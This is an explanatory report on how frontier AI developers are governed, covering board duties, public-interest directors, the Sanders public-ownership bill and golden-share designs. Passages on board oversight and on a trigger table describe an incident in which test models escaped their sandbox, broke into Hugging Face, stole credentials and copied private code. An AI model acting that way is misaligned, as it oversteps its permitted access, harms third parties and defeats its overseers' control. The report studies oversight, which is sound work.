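# Government-appointed and public-interest directors on the boards of frontier AI companies

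## What AI company boards decide, and why some want the public represented on them

A government-appointed director is a voting board member chosen by a government rather than by shareholders. A public-interest director's job is to represent the public, whoever appoints them. Several proposals would put such a director on the board of each frontier AI developer, meaning a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The director would see and question decisions that affect safety, and under some proposals could block them. As of December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a government-appointed director.

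A company's board selects and oversees its leaders, especially the chief executive, and those leaders hire and manage the employees (Anthropic, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). Boards also approve budgets and executive pay, and they advise on long-term strategy, including any sale of the company (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). They oversee risk but do not run the company day to day. Most directors work part-time and rely on papers that management prepares. They can dismiss the chief executive, which is their strongest tool but a blunt one.

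Every director owes fiduciary duties, which legally require acting with care and with loyalty to the company and its shareholders. In an ordinary company, these duties can leave directors little room to consider the public's interests. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Its directors might have thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This structure more easily accommodates a director who speaks for the public. But the company writes its own purpose and has wide leeway in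 deciding how to measure it.

### Which safety decisions reach the board

The most visible of these decisions is whether to release a new model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a delegate makes the final decision within management.

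The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves the judgment to the chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer. They approve a Risk Report every three to six months, then share it and their decisions with the board and the trust that elects most of the board. The report needs approval from both the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead rests largely on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the dangers that other companies' models already pose.

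At Anthropic, the same two officials propose changes to the safety policy itself, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. The board therefore has more control over the policy than over most decisions that managers make under it.

Boards' involvement in the security of model weights mostly consists of receiving reports. Weights are the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, so a thief who copies them has the model. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover security measures, and the board also receives a roadmap of planned improvements. The remit of OpenAI's board committee includes "safety and security", but according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the company has not published how it interprets that phrase.

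Boards have the most difficulty following how a company uses unreleased models internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and public release. Serious harm can occur even before internal deployment. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company patched it and resumed testing on July 7. Employees made those choices, and as of September OpenAI had not disclosed whether its safety committee knew of the earlier failures.

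### Directors, observers and golden-share nominees

A public representative could have a full vote or attend as a board observer, who receives papers and joins the discussion but does not vote. A government could also nominate a director through a golden share, a special share that gives its holder rights such as a veto or a board seat without a large ownership stake. The terms vary by company. The usual position in US law is roughly as follows.

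| | Voting director | Board observer | Golden-share nominee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | One vote on board decisions | None | Normally one vote; any veto belongs to the share's holder |
| Papers | Broad right that comes with the office | Whatever the agreement grants | Same as other directors |
| Legal duties | Care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders | Ordinarily no fiduciary duty; confidentiality under the agreement | Same as other directors, even where the government's wishes differ |
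| Risk of exclusion | Low, outside conflicts of interest and special committees | High; agreements often let the board ask an observer to leave | Low in general, higher when the company and the government are in dispute |

A company cannot easily deny a director access to its information. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), a court in Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, held that a board may withhold its lawyers' advice from a director only in limited circumstances. These include the open formation of a special committee without that director and a sufficiently adversarial relationship between the director and the company. A company in a dispute with its regulator might well try to use the second exception against a government's nominee.

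Board observers depend on their contracts for access to meetings and information. A federal appeals court held in *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019) that two observers were not liable as directors for a misleading share offering, partly because they could not vote and were loyal to the firm that had placed them. So an observer can be openly loyal to the public, but has no vote and no secure right to attend meetings. A well-drafted contract can bring an observer's access closer to a director's. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI lets the chair of the safety committee attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. The chair also receives everything the directors regularly receive, plus anything else they see on AI safety and security.

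### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

A board with a full legal right to dismiss its chief executive used it at OpenAI in 2023, when a nonprofit board controlled the company. Fan and Nguyen give the sequence:

- November 17: The board dismissed Altman, stating that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman lost the board chairmanship and resigned as OpenAI's president the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.
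- November 18: Press reports said that the board wanted Altman and Brockman back, because of pressure from investors and employees.
- November 19: Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming service Twitch, replaced Murati.
- November 20: Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new laboratory. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated the two and resigned. The letter's signatories said Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone.
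- November 21: OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman's return under a new initial board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. Only D'Angelo had sat on the old one.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court or shareholder vote overturned its decision. He returned through a negotiated agreement. The directors could not keep the company intact after dismissing him, because nearly all the staff were ready to leave and a wealthy partner was ready to hire them. A government-appointed director who voted for the dismissal would have faced the same threat.

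The episode is weaker evidence about safety decisions, because an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, prompted the dismissal. Stokel-Walker notes that people still contest the details. Smaller interventions seem to have gone more smoothly since. Not For Private Gain reported that Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no pushback. The public has few details of either delay. A postponed release also harms staff and investors much less than the loss of a chief executive, so the testimony does not show what would happen if the committee tried to stop a major product permanently.

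### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds about 26% of the equity, but a special class of stock gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee has the right to approve company actions on safety and security, and it can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and must set aside stockholders' financial interests. A public-interest director would therefore have the same duty as the other directors on these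 issues, but would differ from them in who appointed that director and who could remove them.

Staffing is the weak point in this oversight. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found that every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. It found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company, and the committee's members are part-time. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

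Anthropic, which went public on November 19, 2026, divides control between its founders and a trust. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and it appoints and removes four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the other three directors, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Public shareholders have the other 49.9%. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

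Some of the trustees have long records of public service, though no government appointed them to the trust. Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs sits on JASON, a group that advises the US government on national security. The trustees' influence on safety is mostly indirect. The trust chooses directors, receives regular briefings, may request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's prospectus did not seem to explicitly require managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

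### Paul Christiano's appointment

The closest existing case to a public seat is that of Paul Christiano, whom the OpenAI Foundation appointed to its board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. On the board of OpenAI Group PBC, Christiano is a non-voting observer. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* placed Christiano on both boards and described the government job in the past tense. The Foundation's own announcement, which is the better source, listed Christiano as still a Senior Tech Advisor at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models.

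The announcement included a conflict-of-interest term barring Christiano, in the government role, from any matter related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. A state's representative, by contrast, would carry the state's concerns into the boardroom and perhaps bring information back. Christiano's recusal keeps the two roles separate, so the government learns nothing about OpenAI from the appointment and loses an experienced evaluator's help with every company's models.

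Christiano has more power than the title of observer suggests. As a Foundation director, Christiano has a say in who sits on the company's board, and as a committee member, a say in whether to halt a release. The appointment also gives the Foundation a second director who does not sit on the company's board. OpenAI had committed to having two such directors within a year of its restructuring, according to *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware News, 2025). But the California memorandum guarantees access to meetings and papers to the committee's chair, Kolter, and not to a second observer.

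### The argument for a public seat

Venture capital firms insist on board seats because their money is at risk. Supporters of a public seat want the same protection for people who stand to lose something other than money. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI tested its models, yet OpenAI's agents stole Hugging Face's internal credentials and copied private code. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and most people own no shares in the company.

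Outsiders learn little about AI companies because the law requires little disclosure, and directors depend on what managers tell them. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) points out that OpenAI's board relied on groups under the chief executive's control for its knowledge of dangerous capabilities.

Finally, the existing directors answer to the company or to bodies it designed. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and the company's outside lawyers describe drafting the trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). OpenAI is a partial exception because two state attorneys general negotiated over its structure, but they did not choose anyone who serves in it. For these reasons, supporters think someone chosen by neither founders nor investors should be present when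 the board decides. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would tie such seats to public ownership of shares, while the law professor Saule Omarova has proposed a golden share for the government.

The first reply is that the same premises equally support outside regulation. A statute can protect people who own no shares, compel companies to disclose what they know, and have officials who owe the company no loyalty enforce the rules, as in bank supervision. California already has some oversight of this kind over OpenAI without a board seat. Senior OpenAI managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change to the company's mission. Federal oversight is looser. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, describe a voluntary system, although the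 White House says reporting security incidents is "not optional". Caputo, who wanted stronger safety teams inside the companies, thought some external regulation would still be necessary.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, came to a similar view. They wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that, in their experience, self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and they called on governments to start building effective regulation.

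Supporters of public representation can still argue that a director can intervene earlier than a regulator. A regulator often learns of a decision from a filing or an incident, whereas a director can question it in draft. The size of this advantage depends on which drafts the board sees. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report before the directors receive it.

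## Board seats that come with public ownership

Shareholders elect directors, so one way to create public seats is to make the public a large shareholder. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to do this, S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), on June 18, 2026. It went to the Senate Finance Committee the same day, and no further action had been recorded by August, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

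### How the bill would work

The bill's text sets out the following steps:

1. The tax falls on any company with more than $200 million in annual gross receipts from AI data centers, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The bill therefore reaches chipmakers and data center operators as well as frontier AI developers.
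2. Each of these companies must separate its AI business from everything else within 90 days. Alphabet, for example, would have to split Google DeepMind from its search and advertising businesses.
3. The AI company issues new shares to the Treasury until the government holds 50% of every class. Limits on new shares in the company's charter do not apply. Whenever the company issues more shares later, it owes the government a matching number.
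4. The shares go into a fund run by a new body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The commission votes the shares and chooses people to sit on each company's board.

Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the president would appoint seven commissioners, with Senate approval, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. One commissioner would represent labor and another public safety or national security. Of three others, one would need experience in managing large public funds, one in AI, and one in privacy. The chair and vice-chair would need no particular expertise, and no more than four commissioners could belong to one party. The bill's official summary describes the AI seat as one for "AI safety expertise," but the bill requires only experience in the "development, deployment, or governance" of AI systems, so a former product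 executive could qualify.

### How many seats, and who can remove the directors

Sanders promised "equal representation on each company's board" in a New York Times essay, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. The bill requires the commission to place representatives on each board "in the largest number the Fund's equity interests entitle it to elect" and doesn't set a fixed number.

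The number of board seats a public fund with half the votes would win would depend on each company's election rules. At companies with cumulative voting, which lets shareholders concentrate their votes on a few candidates, the fund would win about half the seats. Under Delaware's default rule, the candidates with the most votes win, so the fund could take every seat if some private shareholders didn't vote or disagreed. If all the private shareholders voted together against the fund's candidates, the result would be a tie.

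The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The bill has no rule for removing the directors the commission chooses, so ordinary company law would presumably apply. In Delaware, removing a director normally takes a majority of the voting shares. The commission would hold exactly half, so it would need other shareholders' votes to remove a director it had chosen. Otherwise it would have to wait for the next board election or persuade the director to resign.

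The bill also sets looser standards for these directors than for commissioners. Commissioners may not own shares in AI companies or work for one in the two years before appointment or the five years after leaving. The directors need only be "qualified individuals." The disclosure rules also seem to contain a drafting error. The commission must report each year on the positions taken by commissioners who serve on company boards, but another clause bars commissioners from those boards. As written, the bill would give the public a quarterly record of the commission's shareholder votes but no regular account of what the government's directors did.

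### What the directors owe, and to whom

The government's directors must advance five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. In an ordinary company, a director who gave up profits for such goals could face a shareholder lawsuit. The bill makes pursuing them a proper purpose "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company." This rule overrides the company's charter, state law and the duty of public benefit corporations to balance competing interests.

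The bill also grants immunity, so that no representative, and no board action taken under the clause, may be "subject to liability or challenge on the ground that it advanced those goals." If the government's directors and one private director voted to delay a profitable model because it could help hackers, shareholders could not sue the government's directors for putting public safety first or overturn the delay on that ground. They could still sue over self-dealing or carelessness.

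It is less certain whether the immunity protects private directors. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, interprets it in *An End to AI Competition?* as covering private directors who agree with the government's directors. That is plausible, because a lawsuit over the vote would in effect challenge the board's action. But the clause names only representatives and board actions, so a court could treat a claim against a private director personally as separate.

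The five goals are not ranked, which weakens the duty on safety. A director could cite public safety to oppose a release or financial solvency to support it, and the immunity would cover either vote. Roll Call reported that Sanders said the fund's overseers could also work to stop decisions that might cause widespread job losses. OpenAI's directors must already consider only the company's mission when they decide safety questions, so a government director there could have more freedom than the others to weigh other concerns.

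### A worked example

The government must receive new shares as payment for the tax. According to American Action Forum, a company with 100 shares, each carrying one vote, would therefore have to create 100 more to give the government half the company, for a total of 200. An investor who held 20 shares would go from owning 20% of the company to 10%.

A company with N shares and a tax rate of t must issue N × t/(1 − t) new shares. At 50%, that is N. The bill uses a 60% rate to calculate its penalty for underpayment, which gives 1.5N. If a company with 100 shares paid that in shares, the government would hold 150 of 250, a majority.

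The government could also gain a majority through share buybacks. If the company bought back 20 private shares, the fund would own 100 of the remaining 180, or about 56%. No clause requires the fund to return any shares.

Suppose the company has a ten-member board, with five directors from each side. Boards normally act by majority vote, so a tied proposal fails.

| Proposal before the board | Result of a five-to-five tie |
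|---|---|
| Approve a new budget | No new budget |
| Sell or merge the company | No deal |
| Dismiss the chief executive | The chief executive stays |
| Approve a model release that needs the board's consent | The release waits |
| Halt a model release that managers can approve themselves | The release goes ahead |

Either side can block anything that needs the board's approval, but neither can dismiss the chief executive or give managers an order without winning a vote from the other side. The government's power over a release depends on whether the release needs board approval, and the bill doesn't list the decisions that do. At OpenAI and Anthropic, managers normally approve releases. The government's directors could hold up a budget until managers agreed to bring releases to the board, but if a long standoff threatened the company with irreparable injury, a Delaware court could appoint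 a custodian.

A larger bloc would avoid the problem. *First, Do No Harm* (2026), the AI plan of the Abdul for Senate campaign, calls for "democratic board control" through 50% of the board plus one. On a ten-member board, six directors voting together could halt a release.

### Special voting rights at OpenAI and Anthropic

The worked example assumes one vote per share, which is not how OpenAI or Anthropic works. The bill gives the government half of every class of shares but has no provision for classes with special powers, so its effect on these two companies has to be inferred.

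OpenAI has a special class of shares that appoints directors, and the government would presumably receive as many of these shares as the Foundation holds. If the class chooses directors by majority vote, neither holder could then appoint a director without the other's agreement. If the charter instead gives the power to the Foundation by name, the government's shares might not carry it, because the bill overrides limits on issuing shares but does not change the rights attached to them. The government could then own half of OpenAI and appoint no directors.

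The separation rules could matter as much. They bar an AI company from sharing a director with any organization that is not a covered AI company. Unless the Foundation counted as one, most of its directors would have to leave either its board or the company's.

At Anthropic, a second copy of the founders' special share could not also carry 50.1% of the vote, so the founders and the government would most likely have 25.05% each. The government would also receive half of the public shareholders' 49.9%, or 24.95%, for a total of exactly 50%. The founders would lose their majority and could tie with the government only if every public shareholder voted with them.

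Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could face the same problem as OpenAI's Foundation if the government received half of the trust's special class of stock. A bill that halved the two bodies' power to appoint directors would weaken an existing safeguard against investor pressure in order to create a new one.

### Stakes without control

The other public stakes under discussion in the United States are much smaller. OpenAI has talked about giving the government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March 2026 valuation. It would donate the shares to a public wealth fund, but their voting rights were undecided, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Altman wanted every leading US developer to contribute the same share, but none of the others had agreed, Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't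 a 5% stake in the company*. The talks were at an early stage. An earlier American Action Forum piece, *AI*, said Congress would at least have to create the fund and name an agency to hold the shares.

President Trump has also spoken in favor of public stakes, telling reporters in June, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company by early July, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026).

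The closest existing example is the US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government acquired 433 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, and became the largest shareholder. Much of the $8.9 billion price came from grants that Intel was already due to receive. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts stakes in 40 companies since then and regards them as bids for control. However, the Intel stake gives the government little formal control. Better Than Random's *Wind of change* describes it as a passive holding with no board seats and reports that its value had grown almost sixfold.

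As Intel shows, such a stake can make money for the public, but it would not necessarily help the public learn more about safety or give it any say in it. Ordinary shareholders do not see internal risk reports or vote on model releases. Voting rights would not change this at OpenAI, where the Foundation alone appoints the directors. *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (Chivers, 2026) notes that Altman's idea does not include the board seats that Sanders wants. A passive stake could even make the government favor faster releases, because it would profit when the company sells more.

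The government has influenced releases without owning shares. Days before news of the 5% talks, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, Tom's Hardware reported.

### Objections to public ownership

The government would have directors at companies that compete with one another. The Clayton Act, a US antitrust law, bars a person from serving as a director of two competing companies, and American Action Forum argues that government directors with the same goals would create the danger the law is meant to prevent. The commission could send a different person to each board, but they would still represent one owner. The bill forbids the commission to use its shares in any way that coordinates competitors' conduct. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when every director has the same instructions.

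The ban may be too strict from a safety standpoint. One of the best uses of a common owner would be to get rival developers to delay a dangerous capability together, so that none fell behind by waiting. But these companies compete partly on release dates, so a court could well find that a joint delay broke the rule.

A government that owns half of an AI company also regulates it and buys its products. Kalash (2026) warns in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that such a government may be less willing to investigate the company or hold it liable for harm. Universal Asset Owners' *When the State Joins the Cap Table* adds that procurement officers could face accusations of favoring the government's own investment.

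This conflict could be strong under the Sanders bill. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. The total would be $350 billion a year. A safety rule that cut the companies' value by a tenth would reduce the annual payout by about $35 billion, or roughly $100 a person, and voters would notice. The bill forbids using the fund to rescue failing AI companies, but Congress could still rescue them with other money.

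Supporters reply that the main benefit of public ownership is that it lets officials steer companies from the inside. The Nation (2026) argues that this is a better reason for it than the annual dividends, which would be small next to the federal budget. This answers the complaint that the payouts are uncertain, but it makes the next objection harder to dismiss, because officials who care little about safety would have the same votes.

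A president could choose commissioners who shared the administration's politics, within the limits of the congressional lists and a cap of four from one party, which is still a majority of the seven. The fixed grounds for removal would give commissioners some protection, if the courts upheld them, but company directors who displeased the commission would have no similar protection at the next election. American Action Forum expects the pressure to spread to private directors, who might change their votes for fear of government retaliation. Some critics of the bill share Sanders's worry about concentrated power. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) agrees that control by "tech oligarchs" is AI's most urgent risk but prefers a different remedy.

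The American Action Forum also predicts slower innovation, though it offers reasoning rather than measurements. The matching rule gives the prediction some support, because a company would have to give the government one share for every share it sold to raise money, diluting existing owners with twice as many new shares. Sanders accepts slower development as a possible benefit, and his office's announcement quotes him as saying that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down." But the matching rule would make it harder to fund safety research as well as new products, whereas a well-informed board could delay only the dangerous products.

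Kalash proposes a way to keep the public's financial share while avoiding most of these conflicts. A fund separate from any ministry that regulates AI companies or buys from them would hold the stake. The fund's voting rights would be capped or suspended, and it would either take no board seats or give them to independent fiduciaries with a narrow financial mandate. The companies would get no immunity from antitrust or liability law and no preference in government contracts.

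This plan handles political pressure and common ownership much better than the Sanders bill. The government would still profit from the companies it regulates, but the separation would make it harder for officials to act on that interest. However, any directors representing the public would have no safety role. A fiduciary with a purely financial mandate would have little reason to oppose a dangerous release that was likely to make money, so Kalash leaves safety to general laws, independent regulators and the courts.

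## Golden shares: a seat and a veto without a large stake

Under the Sanders bill, the government would get its votes by owning half of each company. With a golden share, it could intervene in a few decisions without buying the company or sharing in its profits.

### British origins and European limits

Margaret Thatcher's government made golden shares common in the 1980s. When it sold Britoil, British Aerospace, British Telecom and Jaguar to private investors, it kept a golden share in each that let it outvote the other shareholders (Omarova, *Bank Governance and Systemic Stability*, 2017). Governments in France, Turkey, Israel and post-communist Europe followed. Most wanted to prevent foreign control of strategic companies or to protect basic services after a sale. Britain still has a golden share in the defense company BAE Systems, and France has one in Thales (Friedman, McAllister and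 colleagues, *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, 2025).

Many European governments used these shares to block foreign takeovers. In several cases between 2000 and 2007, the European Court of Justice ruled against such uses because they restricted the free movement of capital. But in 2002 it upheld Belgium's golden shares in two energy companies. Ministers could oppose only certain decisions about strategic assets, had to act by a deadline, and had to give reasons a court could review. These rulings don't bind the United States, but they show how a government can keep a veto while limiting its discretion.

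### Omarova's design for large banks

Omarova, then a law professor at Cornell, proposed a golden share to prevent financial crises. The government insures bank deposits and so bears much of the loss when a large bank fails, yet it has none of the management rights that shareholders get for bearing risk. Regulators can intervene from outside, but they learn of problems later than insiders do. Omarova called the proposal a thought experiment and left many legal details open.

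Congress would require each covered financial company to issue the federal government one share, worth $1, that would normally pay no dividends. The top company in each group would issue the share, because its executives make strategic decisions and collect data from the whole group. Because federal law would create the share, state company law would not limit its terms.

In normal times, the share would give the government at least one permanent director but not a majority of the board. These directors would be government employees whose main legal duty was to the taxpaying public. This would be a large change, because an ordinary golden-share nominee in the United States owes loyalty to the company. The government's directors would sit on the risk and audit committees and could demand any further information they needed for their duties. The company could not limit their access, even unintentionally,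 and its lawyers could not withhold information from them on grounds of confidentiality.

The company would also need the government directors' approval for a few important decisions, such as its strategic plan, risk policy, executive pay program and choice of outside auditors. Otherwise, these directors would mostly observe and ask questions.

Certain events, or triggers, would give them much more power. Omarova suggests several kinds:

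- poor stress test results, low capital or a bad rating from supervisors
- serious failures of compliance or risk management, especially ones the company did not find, report and fix itself
- a shift toward riskier business, such as rapid growth in one type of asset
- a company's size, since the failure of a larger company would do more damage
- warning signs across the financial system, such as a sudden surge in lending, even if the company itself looked healthy

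The government's directors would normally ask the agency holding the share to activate the powers, and a committee at the agency would decide after consulting other regulators. Omarova wants the agency to have wide discretion and to act early, because a narrow list of triggers could leave it unable to act in an unexpected crisis.

Once a trigger occurred, the government could block any decision by the board or shareholders. Its directors would take effective control of the board. They could suspend dividends and major deals, remove managers, and have risk, legal and audit staff report directly to them. They could also propose that the company stop risky trading, raise more capital or, if milder steps failed, sell parts of its business. Omarova suggests giving the government extra votes on matters critical to financial stability, which would help it pass such proposals.

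These powers would last until the risk fell below the level that triggered them, and the agency would have to document its reasons for giving them up. Omarova hopes the threat of losing control would make managers careful enough that the government would rarely need to use the powers.

### Who would hold the share, and who would check the holder

An existing regulator such as the Federal Reserve could hold the shares, but it would then regulate companies it also helped to run. Omarova prefers a new government corporation, which could pay enough to attract financial experts and would have more protection from political pressure than an ordinary agency. Its money would come from sources such as Federal Reserve revenue or a charge on the industry, so it would not depend on annual votes in Congress. It would exchange information with regulators, and its directors could take part in the regulators'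 reviews of a bank.

The corporation would report to Congress each year, and a panel appointed by the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior US regulators, would audit it. An advisory body of independent experts and public-interest advocates would look for abuses of power and also for failures to act, because an official who misses a crisis can do as much harm as one who meddles.

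Shareholders could sue only if they had owned a minimum percentage of the stock for some time, perhaps a year. Few would succeed, because they would have to prove that the government acted in bad faith and specifically intended to harm them, and that the harm was foreseeable, highly probable and measurable. Omarova openly prioritizes shielding the government from lawsuits over protecting shareholders.

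### The U.S. Steel share

The US government obtained its first golden share in June 2025, when it let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. President Biden had blocked the sale on national security grounds. President Trump ordered a new review and then approved the sale on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. The full agreement is not public, but the companies have disclosed many of its terms.

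The share gives the government the right to appoint and remove one independent director, but no dividends and no other shareholder votes, as Friedman and colleagues explain. It also comes with consent rights, meaning that the company needs the government's approval for certain decisions. They include:

- reducing or delaying the roughly $11 billion that Nippon Steel promised to invest by 2028
- changing U.S. Steel's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or reincorporating abroad
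- closing, idling or selling plants
- moving production or jobs out of the country
- making a significant acquisition of a competing US business
- amending the company's charter, with limited exceptions

Some of these rights expire. The charter, as quoted in Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* (2025), protects the Granite City plant in Illinois until June 2027 and other plants until June 2035. It makes exceptions for temporary idling and for events beyond the company's control, and any covered action taken without consent is void.

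US Steel's charter gives the consent rights to Trump by name, or to someone he designates, while he is president. Under any other president, they pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House nonetheless said the share belonged to "whoever the president is," according to Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025).

The one reported use of the veto came within three months. In September 2025, U.S. Steel told 800 workers at Granite City that the plant would stop operating in November, although it planned to keep paying them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned the chief executive, refused to allow the shutdown and said that Trump would use the golden share. The company reversed its decision within days, according to *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025), which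 cites the Wall Street Journal. *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, treats this as a formal exercise of the veto, but Paoli's account suggests that the threat of one was enough.

The government first filled its U.S. Steel board seat on November 20, when Trump (2025), in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer. Trump gave the consent rights to William Kimmitt, the department's under secretary for international trade. Both appointments last only while they work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise. U.S. Steel's board had seven members in July, according to AIST's *U. S. Steel Announces its Board of Directors* (2025), so the other directors could easily outvote Shapiro. Most of the government's power lies in Kimmitt's right to refuse consent, and the board seat mainly helps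 the government learn of plans sooner.

The U.S. Steel share protects plants, jobs and domestic production, but not safety. Its protection for workers is incomplete. The company can still move work to non-union plants within the United States, one of the union's main fears about the sale, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026).

The legal route would also be hard to copy at an American AI company. The government obtained the share under a law on foreign acquisitions of US businesses. *Tools of Statecraft* argues that the share is legally secure, partly because courts cannot review a president's finding that an acquisition threatens national security. But without a foreign buyer, there is no acquisition to review under that law. To obtain a golden share in OpenAI or Anthropic, the government would normally need a new law or the company's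 agreement.

### The Chinese state's seat at a ByteDance subsidiary

China already has a comparable arrangement at ByteDance, which develops the Doubao AI models and owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of one of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiaries and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats.

TikTok has linked the purchase to a license that the subsidiary needed for its media services in China. According to Techdirt, TikTok has also suggested that the arrangement covers only the Douyin subsidiary, not ByteDance as a whole or TikTok abroad. The investor's owners include a fund connected to China's internet regulator, so controlling online content is a more likely purpose than AI safety. Little is publicly known about how the director has used the seat. The case therefore provides almost no evidence about whether such a director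 could make AI safer.

### Illustration: a golden share at a frontier AI developer

Suppose Congress applied Omarova's design to frontier AI developers. Each would issue a $1 share to a new federal corporation. In normal times, the government's director would sit on the safety committee and see every internal risk report. The company would also need the director's approval for its annual training plan, safety policy, executive pay and choice of outside evaluators.

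The table gives three possible triggers. Omarova does not discuss AI or set time limits, so the details are hypothetical.

| Trigger | Power it switches on | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A model fails a safety evaluation | Block the model's release and any wider use inside the company | Until an outside evaluator confirms that the problem is fixed |
| A serious incident occurs, such as a model escaping a test or a thief copying its weights | Suspend the activity involved, order an outside investigation and have security staff report to the government's director | 90 days, renewable if the corporation publishes its reasons |
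| The company weakens its safety policy, or managers keep making exceptions to it | Restore the earlier standard and block releases that do not meet it | Until two risk reports in a row show that the company is following the standard |

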